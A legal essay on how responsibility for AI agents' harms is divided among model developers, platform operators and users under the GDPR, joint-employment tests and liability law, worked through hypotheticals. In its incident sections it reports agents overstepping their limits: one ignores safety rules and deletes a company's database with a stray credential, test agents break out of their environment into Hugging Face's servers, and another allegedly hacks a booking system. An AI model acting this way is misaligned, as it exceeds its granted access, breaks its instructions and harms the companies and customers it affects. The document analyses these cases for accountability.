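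In data protection law, a filter alone is debatable evidence that its developer is a controller. The ICO includes "risk mitigations" among the decisions through which developers influence deployment, but the European Data Protection Board classifies security measures as non-essential means. The evidence is much stronger if the developer keeps the blocked messages to study misuse, because it is then deciding how long to hold other people's data and using that data for its own purpose.

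The platform operator chooses an agent's default settings, and the user may change them. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which by default asks the user to approve each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, suggests that users change this setting partly because they learn what the model can do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom.

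A user who switches off approvals has made a choice, and a record of it is good evidence against her if the agent then deletes a supplier's files. The figures also suggest that defaults have a strong effect at the start, when users know the product least. But the data comes from a coding tool, and programmers are more likely than shopkeepers to look for the settings.

An unchanged default is better evidence of the operator's control. If the operator sells the agent with approvals off and hides the switch in a submenu, it has in effect decided for most of its customers. The shop may still share responsibility. The Court of Justice treated even choosing from Facebook's menu of statistics as influence, and the AEPD expects a controller to justify the level of autonomy it accepts. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026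 the AEPD also told users not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review their memory and history. Users can follow that advice only if the operator provides the controls and makes them easy to find.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so others can run the models on their own computers. The ICO considers companies that adapt such a model with their own computing resources likely to be separate controllers. The original developer remains the controller of the data it collected for training. If the weights contain personal data, it is also responsible for having published them.

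Publishing a model's weights changes who holds the powers in the table. The developer cannot recall the weights, and it cannot monitor or stop an agent on someone else's machine. It can release a new version but cannot make anyone install it, and others may remove the model's safeguards. A licence may prohibit certain uses, but it gives the developer only weak reserved control if the developer cannot discover a breach.

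If the shop runs the whole agent locally, the AEPD sees no need to analyse responsibility further. More often, a platform operator will host the published model and rent out an agent built on it. The operator then controls updates, monitoring and shutdown, as the developer of a closed model would have, so the shop still depends on a supplier for all three. The ICO warns against a simple division between open and closed models, because developers publish different components on different conditions. A court would therefore have to ask what the developer in the case released and what it can still do.

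### When an agent chooses the means

Suppose a shop tells its AI agent to reduce fraudulent refunds and gives no further instructions. The agent searches customers' social media pages, finds a photograph that seems to show a customer using a kettle they had reported as broken, and refuses the refund. The shop chose the purpose, but it is less clear who determined the means.

*Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, asks whether the controller is the developer that designed the agent or the business that set the task, and what happens if another agent set it. The firm thinks regulators and courts tend to choose whoever can best protect people's rights, which will often be the developer because it can change the product for everyone. Joint control would give each company a share of responsibility, but the firm jokes that it would also avoid answering the question.

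The GDPR allows only people and organisations to be controllers, so an AI agent cannot be one. In many cases, the controller is whoever decided how much to leave to the agent. If a shop switched on its agent's web search, or knew about it and could have switched it off, the shop let the agent choose which data to collect and about whom. The Jehovah's Witnesses community could likewise be a controller although its members decided what to write in their notes.

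The case is harder if the platform operator built in the search and provided no way to limit it. The operator determined an essential means, but a joint controller must also help to determine the purposes. The operator may have no interest in preventing fraud at this shop. The Court of Justice accepted commercial benefit as a purpose in *Fashion ID* and *Russmedia*, so an operator that advertises fraud detection might qualify as a joint controller. One that supplies only a general search tool is less likely to.

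The shop could then be the only controller of a search that it did not plan and could not prevent. The AEPD would reach that result because a controller takes part in an agent's design "at least by the fact of choosing" it. This is reasonable for a bank that can test an agent before buying it, but harsh on a two-person shop. It also leaves a gap in data protection law for suppliers that decide the means of processing without a purpose of their own. A test of actual control would cover the operator, which decided that the search tool would always be available.

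The same reasoning helps when an agent calls another company's agent. If the refund agent asks the delivery company's agent when a parcel arrived, the delivery company answers from its own records and is a separate controller, just as it would be if an employee had phoned to ask.

The situation is different when the second company works for the first. In one of the ICO's examples, a consultancy analyses the queries that people type into another company's application. The consultancy is a processor if it follows instructions, but it could become a joint controller if the instructions are so general that it uses a lot of its own judgement. Agents can give each other very general instructions in ordinary language. A request to check whether a postcode exists leaves little to decide, but a request to find out whether a customer is honest lets the second company's agent choose what to collect.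 The second company also designed its agent to accept such requests.

A party is still responsible only if it knew enough. Fashion ID knew what the Like button did, but perhaps nobody at the shop knows that a second agent exists. In that case, the permissions the shop gave its agent matter. The AEPD recommends a list of approved services and warns that without one, an agent might enter contracts or give consents on a user's behalf. A shop that approved three services can argue that it never authorised a fourth, but a shop that let its agent contact anyone accepted in general terms that strangers might receive its customers' data.

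### Evidence of control

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a provider running an agent for a business client must document whether it is a controller, a processor or a joint controller, and calls this a legal analysis, not a technical one. Most of the facts needed for that analysis, however, are in technical records.

| Record | What it can prove | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
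| Activity logs | What each component received and produced, and in what order | Platform operator and model developer; the user may see a summary |
| Configuration records | Which settings applied, who changed them and what else was available | Platform operator |
| Permission grants | Which accounts and data the agent could reach, and who allowed it | User, platform operator and tool provider |
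| Update histories | Which version was running, and who could delay or reverse a change | Model developer and platform operator |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate activity logs for each component, so that investigators can see how each one contributed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) similarly sorts the records of a test run as coming from the test, the software around the model, or the model itself.

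Suppose the refund agent applied a 14-day limit when the law allowed longer. If the limit appears in the policy the shop uploaded, the shop introduced it. If it appears only in the system instructions, the platform operator probably did. If it first appears in the model's reply, neither company wrote it, and an investigator would then look at the model and at whoever decided that nobody would check its answers.

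A configuration record has to show which settings were available as well as which one was in effect. An entry reading "approvals: off" does not show whether the shop turned approvals off, left them off or had no way to turn them on. The operator may need to produce an old version of the settings page to prove that the shop had a choice.

Even good records have gaps. An agent may use a company account for many employees' requests, so the tool provider's log may not show which employee made a given request. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated text can influence an agent and then disappear before anyone investigates. It mentions keeping logs for at least six months, the minimum in the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules are unlikely to cover an ordinary refund agent, and a customer may sue long after six months.

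Running the agent again may not reproduce what happened. The AEPD says the same input can lead to different actions at different times, and suggests recording the inputs, the intermediate steps and the settings that govern randomness. These records contain a lot of personal data, which gives companies a lawful reason to delete them early. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests redacted versions for incident reports, and a court could accept similarly redacted records. The settings and update history, which matter most for proving control, contain little about customers, so they are easier to keep.

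The party with the least control usually has the least access to these records. The customer with the broken kettle has a few emails. She can ask a data controller for the personal data it holds about her, but that right would not normally give her the operator's settings or the developer's update history. The shop can see somewhat more, but the operator it wants to blame holds most of the evidence the shop would need to prove that it could not have prevented the refusal.

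According to the ICO's 2024 analysis, a business that lacks enough information to make decisions about the processing should ask the developer for it, or else recognise that it does not control part of the processing and identify who does. Similarly, if the operator in a lawsuit withholds records that would show what the shop could change, that could be some evidence that the shop could change very little.

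A presumption against whoever withholds records would have to cover records that a company could reasonably have kept but did not, because otherwise the safest policy would be to log nothing. It should also apply to small companies that run their own agents, since a shop running a downloaded model on its own server holds every log and could delete the damaging ones. Sometimes nobody can produce the evidence, as when a web page changed an hour after the agent read it and no one had reason to save a copy. The ordinary burden of proof then applies, and it generally falls on the person who was harmed.

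## Results for model developers, platform operators and users

Suppose a letting agency in Dublin manages flats for sixty landlords and uses an AI agent to arrange repairs. The agent runs on a platform operator's software, which relies on a model that the developer hosts. The operator connected the agent to email and payments and wrote its standing instructions, which are to ask every suitable contractor in the agency's address book for a quote, give each one full details of the problem, and book promptly. The operator also made "no approval needed" the default, which the agency could have changed but never did. The agency set the goal of getting faults repaired quickly and gave the agent access to its mailbox. The developer deletes the text of each run once it ends.

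A tenant writes that water is coming through her bathroom wall and that she has a lung disease, which damp makes worse. The agent forwards her whole message to twelve contractors. One builder wrongly concludes from it that the wall is rotten and offers to rebuild the bathroom for €18,000, and the agent accepts on the landlord's behalf. The only fault was a worn seal around the bath, but nobody at the agency reads the emails until the builder has finished. The landlord had allowed the agency to spend up to €500 on a repair without asking him, but nobody had told the agent.

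The contracts among the three businesses make the agency "solely responsible" for whatever the agent does, but the tenant and the landlord signed none of them. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* points out that the difficult question is which of the people and companies behind the software should be held responsible.

| Party | The tenant's health details | The €18,000 repair |
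|---|---|---|
| Letting agency | Controller, and in breach (settled) | Liable to the landlord for exceeding its authority (settled) |
| Platform operator | At least a processor (settled), and arguably a joint controller (extension) | Responsible alongside the agency (extension) |
| Model developer | Probably only a processor (disputed) | Not responsible, unless the mistake arose in the model and the developer could reasonably have prevented it (extension) |

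"Settled" means that existing law supports the result. "Extension" means that a court or legislature would have to apply a rule from another situation by analogy. "Disputed" means that regulators applying the same definition disagree.

### The tenant's health details

The agency is a controller of the tenant's data because it gave the agent access to the mailbox and decided that the agent would read her message to get the leak repaired. Although the software composed the emails, a controller is responsible for how much freedom it gives an agent. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless the person has explicitly consented or another listed exception applies, and it limits any disclosure to what the purpose requires. The contractors needed only an address and a description of the leak. The word "urgent" would have been enough to convey the urgency without mentioning the tenant's illness.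 A regulator could already reach this result by applying the GDPR directly, without relying on an analogy.

The platform operator signed as a processor, but in its instructions it decided which data to share ("full details") and who receives it ("every suitable contractor"). The European Data Protection Board reserves both decisions for controllers. On a strict view, the agency adopted those instructions as its own when it subscribed, but that is hard to accept if the agency never saw them. A processor must also warn the controller if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, a duty that makes little sense when the processor wrote the instruction.

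The case for joint control is weakest on purpose. The operator charges a flat subscription and has no particular interest in this bathroom. In *Fashion ID*, commercial benefit was enough, but the retailer there gained publicity directly from the transmission at issue. The operator gains only indirectly, because an agent that finds builders quickly is easier to sell. A court could treat that as a purpose, but this would go a step further than existing judgments. If the operator also charged contractors for each enquiry, each of the twelve emails would have earned it money, and it could hardly deny being a joint controller.

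### The needless repair

The landlord does not need a functional test to claim against the agency. A letting agency is its landlord's agent in the ordinary legal sense and can bind him to contracts. The builder did not know about the €500 limit and may have been entitled to assume that an agency which regularly orders repairs had authority to order this one. If so, the landlord has to pay the builder and can recover the money from the agency because it exceeded its authority. Blaming the software would not help the agency. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that addresses this excuse and concludes that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

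Under the economic reality test, the agency does not count as dependent on the platform, even though it cannot negotiate the terms or inspect the model. It sets its own fees, finds its own landlords and can move to another platform, so it resembles the hotels on a booking website more than Uber's drivers. Even if it were dependent, it would owe the landlord the same amount.

To apply the joint employment tests to the operator, a court would have to treat the booking as the work and look at who controlled how it was done.

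- Under *Bonnette*, the result is unclear. The agency took the agent on and can drop it, while the operator directs its method and keeps its records.
- Under *Zheng*, the operator looks responsible. The booking ran on its system, it was part of the service the operator sells, and the same procedure would have run for any other agency.
- Under *Salinas*, the operator looks responsible too, because the two businesses divided the decisions between them. The agency set the goal and the operator set the method.

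The operator had all three kinds of control. It exercised actual control through its instructions and its default, and indirect control through the model, which turned a general instruction to book promptly into the acceptance of a particular quote, much as the bilingual supervisors in *Salinas* passed on the foremen's orders. It also had reserved control, since it could have made the software hold every large booking for approval. The exception for quality standards would not help the operator, because a rule that the agent must book promptly, combined with a default that nobody checks the booking, governs the pace and method of the work.

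This reasoning persuasively identifies who had influence, but it does not give the landlord a claim. The tests come from American statutes on wages and unions, and no Irish statute applies them to software. He would have to sue the operator in negligence, and common-law courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to someone the defendant never dealt with. The EU's revised product liability law does not cover such losses. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies.

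So the operator may have had more influence over the booking than the agency did and still owe the landlord nothing. If a legislature wanted a different result, it would have to stop the operator from relying on its contract with the agency and also let outsiders claim for financial loss. The first change would achieve little without the second. The present position gives operators only limited reassurance, because Melcher, Culp and Harned, in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, advise companies building agents that the allocation of liability "remains unresolved" and that building the technology may not protect them from liability.

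### The model developer

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) identifies fundamental gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. The letting case shows why it is hard to assign responsibility to developers. The developer in that case influenced every sentence the agent wrote but knew nothing about the tenant, the landlord or the bathroom.

The closest precedent for the disclosure is IAB Europe, the trade association that became a joint controller by writing a standard for other companies. The developer is similar in several ways. It publishes usage rules that bind its customers, can suspend those who break them, and earns money when people use its models. Unlike IAB Europe, it also receives the data.

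However, IAB Europe's rules prescribed how to record and share a particular kind of personal data, and that recording was the processing in dispute. A general usage policy prohibits conduct such as fraud and harassment, but leaves customers to decide what to send and to whom. The developer's rules did not require the agent to tell twelve contractors about a tenant's lung health. Even IAB Europe was not automatically responsible for what others later did with the data, and the operator's emails to contractors are at least as remote from the developer's rules as that later use was from IAB Europe's.

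The comparison with IAB Europe would count against a developer that wrote more specific rules. Suppose it published a standard format for agents to pass tasks to outside businesses, required platforms to use it, and designed it to carry the whole original message. The developer would then have decided which data agents sent with each task, for its own purpose of getting the format adopted, which is very close to what IAB Europe did.

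On these facts, the developer is better seen as a processor working for another processor, the platform operator. The UK regulator's view of closed models, however, would probably make it a joint controller even without such a format. The agency and operator decided whose messages the agent would read and who would receive them. Training affected how much of the tenant's message the model repeated, but the operator's instruction to give "full details" explains most of the disclosure.

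A model developer can be compared to a fast-food franchisor, whose quality standards do not make it the employer of each restaurant's staff. The developer's usage policy, the model's built-in refusals and any advice to have a person check important decisions are standards of the same kind. If the policy had required human approval for large payments and the operator had ignored it, the developer would have been in the position of a franchisor whose hygiene rule a restaurant owner had broken. The developer could have suspended the operator only if it had known about the violation.

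The comparison with a franchisor understates the developer's role in one respect. A franchisor does not cook the food, but the developer's model, running on the developer's computers, produced the sentence that accepted the builder's quote. That makes the developer more like a chain that places its own cook in every kitchen, which could not claim that it only sets standards. But such a chain would know its menu, whereas the developer answers requests from thousands of businesses and cannot know what a landlord in Dublin has authorised. Producing the output should therefore not be enough to make the developer responsible, and the result should depend on where the mistake arose.

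The operator told the agent to book promptly, and nobody gave it a spending limit. The model did roughly what the operator's instructions required, so the operator and the agency are mainly responsible for the mistake. If the agency had entered the €500 limit, the operator's software had passed it on, and the model had ignored it, the developer would have had the most influence over the mistake, because neither business's instructions would have caused it. The operator could still have enforced the limit with ordinary software that blocks larger bookings, instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction.

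A single lapse of this kind is weak evidence against the developer, since every model makes some mistakes and the operator knew that when it built the product. The case is much stronger if an update made the model overlook spending limits more often, and the developer saw this in its own tests but released the update without warning operators, who could not refuse it. Only the developer would then have known about the problem, and it could have prevented the harm.

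Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also bases liability on knowledge. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts his 2024 dissent from the agency's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate consumer reviews. Ferguson thought that the supplier of a product with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Ferguson's rule would protect the developer from responsibility for a platform that misused its model. It fits less well where the customer's purpose is lawful and the fault lies in the model, because what matters then is what the supplier knows about its own product.

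If liability depends heavily on what a developer knew, a developer could reduce its exposure by testing less. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, observes that society relies heavily on the leading developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event, used alone, is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and calls for regulation under which public bodies or neutral experts check developers' work in advance. A court can reduce the problem by asking what reasonable testing would have revealed, but only if someone has established what reasonable testing is. This is one reason liability works better alongside regulation.

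An article in Lawfare raises a different objection. Continued development of AI may bring benefits, such as fewer road accidents, that users will not pay for today, and imposing liability on developers and users too readily may delay them. This is a good argument against making the developer answer for every agent built on its model. It is weaker against a rule limited to faults that the developer knew about or should have found, because that rule does not affect ordinary commercial uses, and without it a user such as a landlord would pay for the developer's experiment.

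The size of the gap also depends on the kind of harm. The landlord lost only money, so he would have a difficult negligence claim against the developer even if the model were clearly faulty. Suppose the same fault had instead made the agent turn on the water during the repair, and the flood had ruined the tenant's furniture. Under the revised product liability law, she could claim against the manufacturer of a defective component as well as the manufacturer of the whole product, so the developer could be liable to her if its model made the agent defective.

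### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact in the letting case and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed fact | Effect on the disclosure | Effect on the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains its model on the tenant's message | No change to the disclosure itself, but the developer is now a controller of the retraining | None |
| The operator runs an open-weight model on its own servers | The developer drops out | The developer answers at most for choices it made before release |
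| The agency removes an approval step | None, unless the step covered emails | Responsibility moves from the operator towards the agency |
| The user is a private person | The user may have no duties under the GDPR | The "solely responsible" term may not bind the user |
| The operator and the developer are one company | Joint control becomes more likely | The company cannot blame its model supplier |

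The retraining result is settled law, because the developer would be using the data for its own product. But retraining is a separate operation from sending the twelve emails, so it does not make the developer responsible for them. The tenant has another complaint, about the retraining, though she may never find out that it happened.

An operator that hosts the model itself takes on most of the developer's powers. If the model exceeds a spending limit, the operator is mainly responsible because it selected the model and could have tested it. The developer might still be responsible if it concealed a serious flaw when it published the weights. If the agency hosted the model and built the whole agent itself, it would hold nearly every power, and "solely responsible" would fairly describe it.

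The approval step matters more in the repair case. Suppose the operator's default had been to hold each booking for approval, and the agency had switched this off because its staff disliked the interruptions. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that users can often override such settings, which increases both the agent's autonomy and the risk. The agency would then have made the choice that the operator made for it in the original facts. The operator would keep some responsibility because it still wrote the instruction to book promptly, and it would keep more if it had used its screens to urge customers to turn approvals off. The agency's liability to the landlord would be the same as before, and the change would affect only whether he should also have a claim against the operator.

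The data protection result is different for a private user. Suppose a woman uses the agent to arrange repairs to her own bathroom, and it forwards a message in which her father, who lives with her, describes his illness. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so she would probably have no duties under it. The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for such activities, so the operator would become the more important defendant. If she were letting the flat to a tenant, she would probably lose the exemption, because collecting rent is not a purely household activity.

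She would also have a better argument against the contract, because under EU consumer law an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer. A court might therefore disregard "solely responsible" without using a functional test. That protects her against the operator, but an outsider harmed by her agent still needs someone to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user chose a goal that was hard to achieve by ordinary means, but few people would expect a booking assistant to break into a computer. Whoever built the agent was better placed to foresee and prevent that.

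If one company trained the model and ran the platform, the landlord would only have to separate the company's part in the mistake from the agency's, without showing whether the mistake arose in the instructions or in the model. The company also could not claim that it did not know how a platform had used its model. For the disclosure, the company would have decided the essential means as operator and shaped the model's behaviour as developer. This strengthens the case for joint control, but joint control would still require a purpose. The agency would have no better defence against the tenant or the landlord.

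### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was a coding tool from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Brinsa, it ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment and decided to fix it on its own. It found a credential for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The backups were stored close enough to be lost too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and no system required a person to confirm it.

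The roles were the same as in the letting case, with Anthropic as the model developer, Cursor as the platform operator and PocketOS as the user. But the model played a larger part here, because PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules and the agent broke them. Ferguson has claimed that when AI companies said a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. The PocketOS case only partly fits that pattern, as Brinsa observes, because the agent disobeyed its instructions but stayed within the access it had. Brinsa argues that access usually determines how much damage an agent can do.

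Under functional tests, the broken rules would be evidence about the developer and the available credential would be evidence about PocketOS, but neither would be enough to settle who is responsible. Anthropic's responsibility would depend on how often the model ignored such rules, what Anthropic's tests had shown and what it had told Cursor. PocketOS could have kept a credential that could delete its database out of the agent's reach, and it would remain the obvious defendant if one of its rental customers lost bookings. The cloud provider is relevant too, because it can require a person to confirm a deletion before carrying it out, which might have prevented the loss whatever the model did. The letting case has no equivalent safeguard, since no one would expect an email service to question an acceptance of a builder's quote.

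PocketOS was also the main victim. Unlike an outsider, it would ordinarily be bound by its contracts with its suppliers, except for any disclaimer that the law made void.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembles the variant in which one company is both developer and operator, except that OpenAI was also the user. It had trained the models, built their test environment and given them their task. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint California later filed, about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. The material they reached included five customer datasets. The broadcaster KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

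The lawsuits named OpenAI because no contract among suppliers obscured who was responsible. A public interest law group sued first, on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes its argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group also alleges OpenAI knew the agents were running without proper safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The Wall Street Journal's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI built the models, tested them without adequate controls and failed to contain them. He added that people who create and operate such machines cannot "pass off the blame" to the machines.

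Bonta's statement describes practical control, but his legal claims rest on other law. The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also asks the court to end a public nuisance, an interference with rights that many people share. As with the landlord's claim, proving control is not enough. The dispute is about what OpenAI knew and whether its precautions were adequate. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

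OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. If other laboratories had seen the same problem, that might show it is hard to solve, but it would also make it easier to foresee.

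The incident suggests that a functional test should count unused powers. OpenAI was not directing the agents when they entered Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. A functional test that counts only the control a company was exercising at that moment could therefore excuse OpenAI because its controls had failed. A functional test that counts the powers OpenAI held beforehand, over the isolation of the test environment, the monitoring and the decision to test the agents at all, would not excuse it. By the same reasoning, the letting platform's lack of an approval step counts against it.

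A test based on control also covers harm that occurs before a company has sold anything. Product liability law generally applies to products that a business has supplied or put into service, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal evaluation. Jahangir reports that recent incidents have prompted debate in Europe about who should be responsible for harm during testing.

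Even here, "one company" is a simplification, because California named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It asks for a penalty of $2,500 from each for every violation it proves. If the two dispute which was responsible for the tests, the court may have to look at who made the decisions inside the group.

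## Dividing liability among those found responsible

When several companies are responsible for the same harm under a functional test, other rules determine how much the injured person can collect from each and how the companies then share the loss.

Under joint and several liability, the injured person may recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, but cannot recover more than that loss in total. Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share. A company that has paid more than its share may be able to recover the excess from the others, in proportion to their shares, through a claim for contribution. An indemnity shifts a loss to another party under a contract or rule of law, regardless of the parties' shares.

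### The €18,000 repair

Suppose a new statute let the landlord claim against all three businesses for the €18,000 he lost on the needless bathroom repair. Suppose too that the developer was partly at fault because it had released an update knowing the change made the model quicker to accept the first offer. A court divides liability 20% to the developer, 50% to the platform operator and 30% to the letting agency.

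| Situation | Landlord recovers | Developer bears | Operator bears | Agency bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All can pay, no indemnity | €18,000 | €3,600 | €9,000 | €5,400 |
| Operator insolvent, several-only liability | €9,000 | €3,600 | €0 | €5,400 |
| Operator insolvent, joint and several liability | €18,000 | €7,200 | €0 | €10,800 |
| All can pay, agency has indemnified operator | €18,000 | €3,600 | €0 | €14,400 |

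The choice between the two kinds of liability matters most when one of the responsible parties cannot pay. If the operator is insolvent, the landlord loses half his money under several-only liability. Under joint and several liability he recovers all of it, and the developer and agency must cover the operator's €9,000. If they divide that sum in proportion to their own shares, each pays twice what it would otherwise have owed.

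Some legal systems do not redistribute a missing share in this way, so whichever party the landlord sues for the full amount bears all of the missing share. If the developer paid him €18,000, it could recover only the agency's €5,400 and would bear €12,600. If the agency paid him instead, it could recover only the developer's €3,600 and would bear €14,400.

This can be harsh on the developer. It was 20% at fault but bears 40% of the loss with redistribution, or 70% without it if the landlord collects everything from the developer. The developer is probably also the richest of the three, so the landlord has good reason to sue it first. But someone has to bear the missing €9,000, and the landlord did nothing wrong. The agency chose the operator and the developer accepted it as a customer, so either could have asked whether it was insured. This argument is weaker against a company with 2% of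 the fault, which might also have to pay everything. Joint and several liability therefore makes it more important not to hold a company responsible for trivial influence.

Under Ireland's Civil Liability Act 1961, wrongdoers who cause the same damage are already each liable for all of it. The landlord's difficulty under present Irish law is showing that the operator and developer owe him anything.

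### Data protection and wage law

Under Article 82(4) of the GDPR, each controller or processor responsible for damage from the same processing is liable to the victim for "the entire damage". One that has paid in full may then recover from the others the part that corresponds to their responsibility, under Article 82(5). A controller or processor is exempt from liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

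Suppose a court awards the tenant €3,000 because the AI agent told twelve contractors about her lung disease. She can collect all of it from the agency, even if the main cause was the operator's instruction to send "full details". The agency can then claim the operator's share. The Court of Justice's principle that joint responsibility need not be equal affects what the companies owe each other but does not reduce what the tenant receives.

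It also matters less to her whether the operator is a joint controller or only a processor, because a processor that breaches its own duties under the regulation or disobeys the controller's lawful instructions is also liable for the entire damage. But the rule covers only companies involved in "the same processing". If one of the contractors later used her message for his own purpose, the agency would not automatically have to pay for the resulting harm.

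American wage law also lets workers collect everything they are owed from one joint employer, but it generally gives that employer no right to recover from the others. In the leading case, Murray Portnoy had financed a New York security company and owned half of it, while Michael Stern managed the guards. Some guards worked 70 or 80 hours a week, and the company paid the ordinary rate for overtime and falsified the payroll records to hide it. Portnoy did not supervise the guards day to day, but the courts held that he was also their employer because he controlled the company's finances and gave Stern instructions. The trial judge ordered him to pay $157,756, half in unpaid wages and half in damages.

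Portnoy wanted Stern and two others to share his liability, but Judge Cardamone (1999), in *Herman v. RSR Security Services Ltd*, held for the Second Circuit that he had no right to contribution or indemnity. Neither appears in the text or legislative history of the Fair Labor Standards Act. Congress passed the Act to protect employees and gave it a detailed set of remedies, which Cardamone thought judges should not extend. Portnoy could not rely on New York law either, because the federal scheme displaced it.

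The Ninth Circuit reached the same result. ESSG, a staffing company, ran the payroll for workers who unloaded deliveries for a grocery store. Another staffing company told ESSG's payroll clerk to pay overtime hours at the ordinary rate, and she did. The other companies agreed to judgments with the Labor Department, leaving only ESSG in the case. It had to pay about $78,500 in overtime and an equal amount in damages. ESSG argued that joint and several liability necessarily brings a right to contribution. Judge Graber (2020) rejected this argument in *Eugene Scalia v. Essg, LLC*, reasoning that joint and several liability exists to ensure that victims can recover in full.

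According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2021), no other federal appeals court had decided whether one employer could claim contribution from another under the Act. Cardamone cited decisions from three other circuits, but they concerned a different kind of claim. In one of them, *Lyle v. Food Lion* (1992), Food Lion sought indemnity from its employee Tew for what the Fourth Circuit, in a passage quoted by Overtime Law Blog, called "its own violation". In *Martin v. Gingerbread House*, another of the three decisions, the Tenth Circuit recounts the reasoning behind these cases, which is that an employer would have less reason to obey the law if it expected to recover its losses from its employees. That concern is weaker between two employers, because each still bears its own share after contribution.

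Neither *Herman* nor the ESSG decision found that contribution would be unfair. ESSG argued that it would make employers more careful, and Graber replied "Maybe so" but left the question to Congress. Under the American rule, the developer in the letting case could have to pay the full €18,000 even though its share is only 20%. One defence of this rule is that a company facing the whole bill takes more care, but a company that expected victims to sue a richer partner might take less. A legislature writing a rule for AI agents would do better to copy the GDPR, which protects the victim equally well and divides the cost more fairly.

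### When contracts decide who pays

A term that makes the agency "solely responsible" cannot defeat the landlord's claim, so the landlord can still collect €18,000 from any of the three. But an indemnity can decide who ultimately pays most of that sum. If the agency has indemnified the operator, it must reimburse the operator's €9,000 as well as pay its own €5,400. The operator bears its own share if the agency cannot pay, so it still has some reason to prevent expensive mistakes.

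A liability cap can have a similar effect. Suppose there is no indemnity, and the agency pays the landlord in full and then claims €9,000 from the operator. If the contract caps the operator's liability at a year's fees, and the fees are €200 a month, the operator might owe only €2,400. Whether the cap applies to a contribution claim would depend on its wording and the governing law.

Courts ordinarily enforce such terms between businesses. In *Sanchez Oil & Gas Corporation v. Crescent Drilling & Production, Inc*, Judge Jones (2021) treated an indemnity for wage claims as a question of contract interpretation. Crescent supplied a worker to Sanchez's oil and gas sites and promised to indemnify Sanchez for claims resulting from Crescent's own breach of wage law. The worker sued Sanchez for overtime. Sanchez settled and asked Crescent to pay, but Crescent replied that the worker was an independent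 contractor, so it had broken no law. The Fifth Circuit sent the case back for trial, partly to determine whether he was an employee under the economic reality test. The court needed that functional test to decide whether Crescent had committed a breach that the contract required it to pay for.

Software suppliers can face similar claims. Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022) describes a mortgage company whose workers sued over pay for missed meal breaks. The company blamed its supplier's payroll software, which it said had failed to identify that extra pay was due. The supplier blamed the company's own failures. A federal judge in California let the company's claims against the supplier for breach of contract and indemnity proceed, including one for equitable indemnity, which rests on fairness instead of an express promise.

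A court is most likely to refuse to enforce an indemnity that would shift the loss back to the person the law protects. In a 2001 case, Bell Atlantic had required a chauffeur to set up his own corporation and indemnify Bell Atlantic for losses connected with his services. He later proved that he was an employee, and Bell Atlantic tried to use the indemnity against him. The judge refused to enforce it because employers could otherwise contract out of the wage statute.

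In *Copper v. Cavalry Staffing, LLC* (2021), Judge Block distinguished that case from an agreement between two businesses to split a wage claim equally. The workers had settled for $460,000, but the first business had paid only half, so enforcing the agreement would give the workers a second source of money. Block also doubted that a typical indemnity encourages violations, since employers regularly insure against liability. Several other trial judges in the circuit had taken a stricter view, and Epstein Becker Green's *Contractual Indemnification May Not Guard Against FLSA Claims* warns that courts sometimes refuse to enforce indemnities for wage claims on public policy grounds.

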